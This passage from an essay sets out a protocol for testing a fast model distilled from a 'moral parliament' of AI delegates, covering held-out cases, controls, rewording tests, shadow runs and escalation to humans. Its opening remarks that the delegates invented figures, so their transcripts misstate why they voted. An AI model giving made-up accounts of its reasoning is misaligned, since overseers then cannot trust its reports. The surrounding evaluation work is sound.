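The objection also idealises the parliament. Zohny's delegates invented figures, so a transcript isn't a reliable account of why they voted as they did. The record of scores and deals is more trustworthy, because the software uses it to cast the votes.

A fast model can keep something similar. If it predicts a score for each theory and ordinary software combines the scores, the developer can report that the agent left the folder alone because the predicted Kantian score for deletion was 0.1. That account is accurate but incomplete, because the reason for the low score remains hidden inside the network. It is probably enough for an agent that sorts email. But when people are entitled to reasons before the agent acts, as when it would cut off a tenant's water without an emergency, it should escalate however accurate its fast model is.

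### A test protocol

The following procedure would test a distilled parliament. Its sessions would cost about $400 in total, at the earlier price of five cents each. The sample sizes and limits are illustrative, and a payments agent would need larger samples and stricter limits.

1. **Write down the acceptable losses first.** Wang proposes a Distillation Loss Statement that records the intended use, the main score, the other capabilities that matter, the measured losses and why the remaining ones are acceptable. Setting the limits before the test stops the developer from adjusting them to fit the results.

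2. **Collect 1,000 new cases in three groups.** Take 500 at random from the agent's recent work, 300 that divide the delegates or have high stakes, and 200 from a setting that the training data didn't cover, such as a new department. The delegates can find divided cases cheaply by scoring options without a debate. Remove near-copies of training cases. In the chess study, 14.7% of the ordinary test positions also appeared in the training data.

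3. **Hold six sessions on each case.** Vary the speaking order and the wording. Five sessions set the majority verdict and the average vote shares, and the sixth shows how well a single live session would do. This costs $300.

4. **Run the fast model and the two controls.** The controls are an untrained model and a student trained with different credences. Let the fast model apply its normal escalation rule, but record the answer it would have given on the escalated cases too.

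5. **Report each group separately.** With 300 hard cases, an agreement rate of about 59% has a margin of error of nearly 6 points. If the developer relied on the 50 or so hard cases in a random sample of 500, it would be about 14 points. For a single everyday figure, weight the groups by how often they occur in real use.

6. **Test rewording and buried facts.** Give the fast model four versions of 200 of the cases, which costs well under a dollar. Then build 100 pairs of raw records that differ in one buried fact, and hold five sessions on a clear description of each record, for another $50.

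7. **Test the reasons.** For 100 decisions, remove the fact that the explanation relies on and check whether the student's scores move as the explanation implies.

8. **Run the model without letting it act.** Have it record decisions beside the existing system for a few weeks, and send 1,000 of the decisions it would have kept, chosen at random, to the parliament for $50. If the sample contains no serious mistakes, the true rate is probably below 0.3%.

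| Measure | Example of a limit |
|---|---|
| Agreement on kept cases, in each group | No more than 2 points below the sixth session |
| Predicted vote shares | Within 10 points of the real ones on average |
| Loss to each theory | No more than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Rewording | Changes the student's verdict no more often than the parliament's |
| Buried facts | The student's verdict changes in 90% of the pairs where the parliament's does |
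| Reasons | Scores move as the explanation implies in 80% of decisions |
| Mistakes that no theory would defend | None in the high-stakes cases |

When the model fails, the developer should return to the comparisons that separate the sources of loss to find the cause. If the model fails only on the unfamiliar group, the developer can still use it where it passed and escalate everything from the new department until there are enough sessions to retrain it. If it fails on buried facts, the developer has to change the model's inputs, because more verdicts on tidy descriptions won't help. After any repair, the final test needs fresh cases, because the developer has used the old ones to improve the model.
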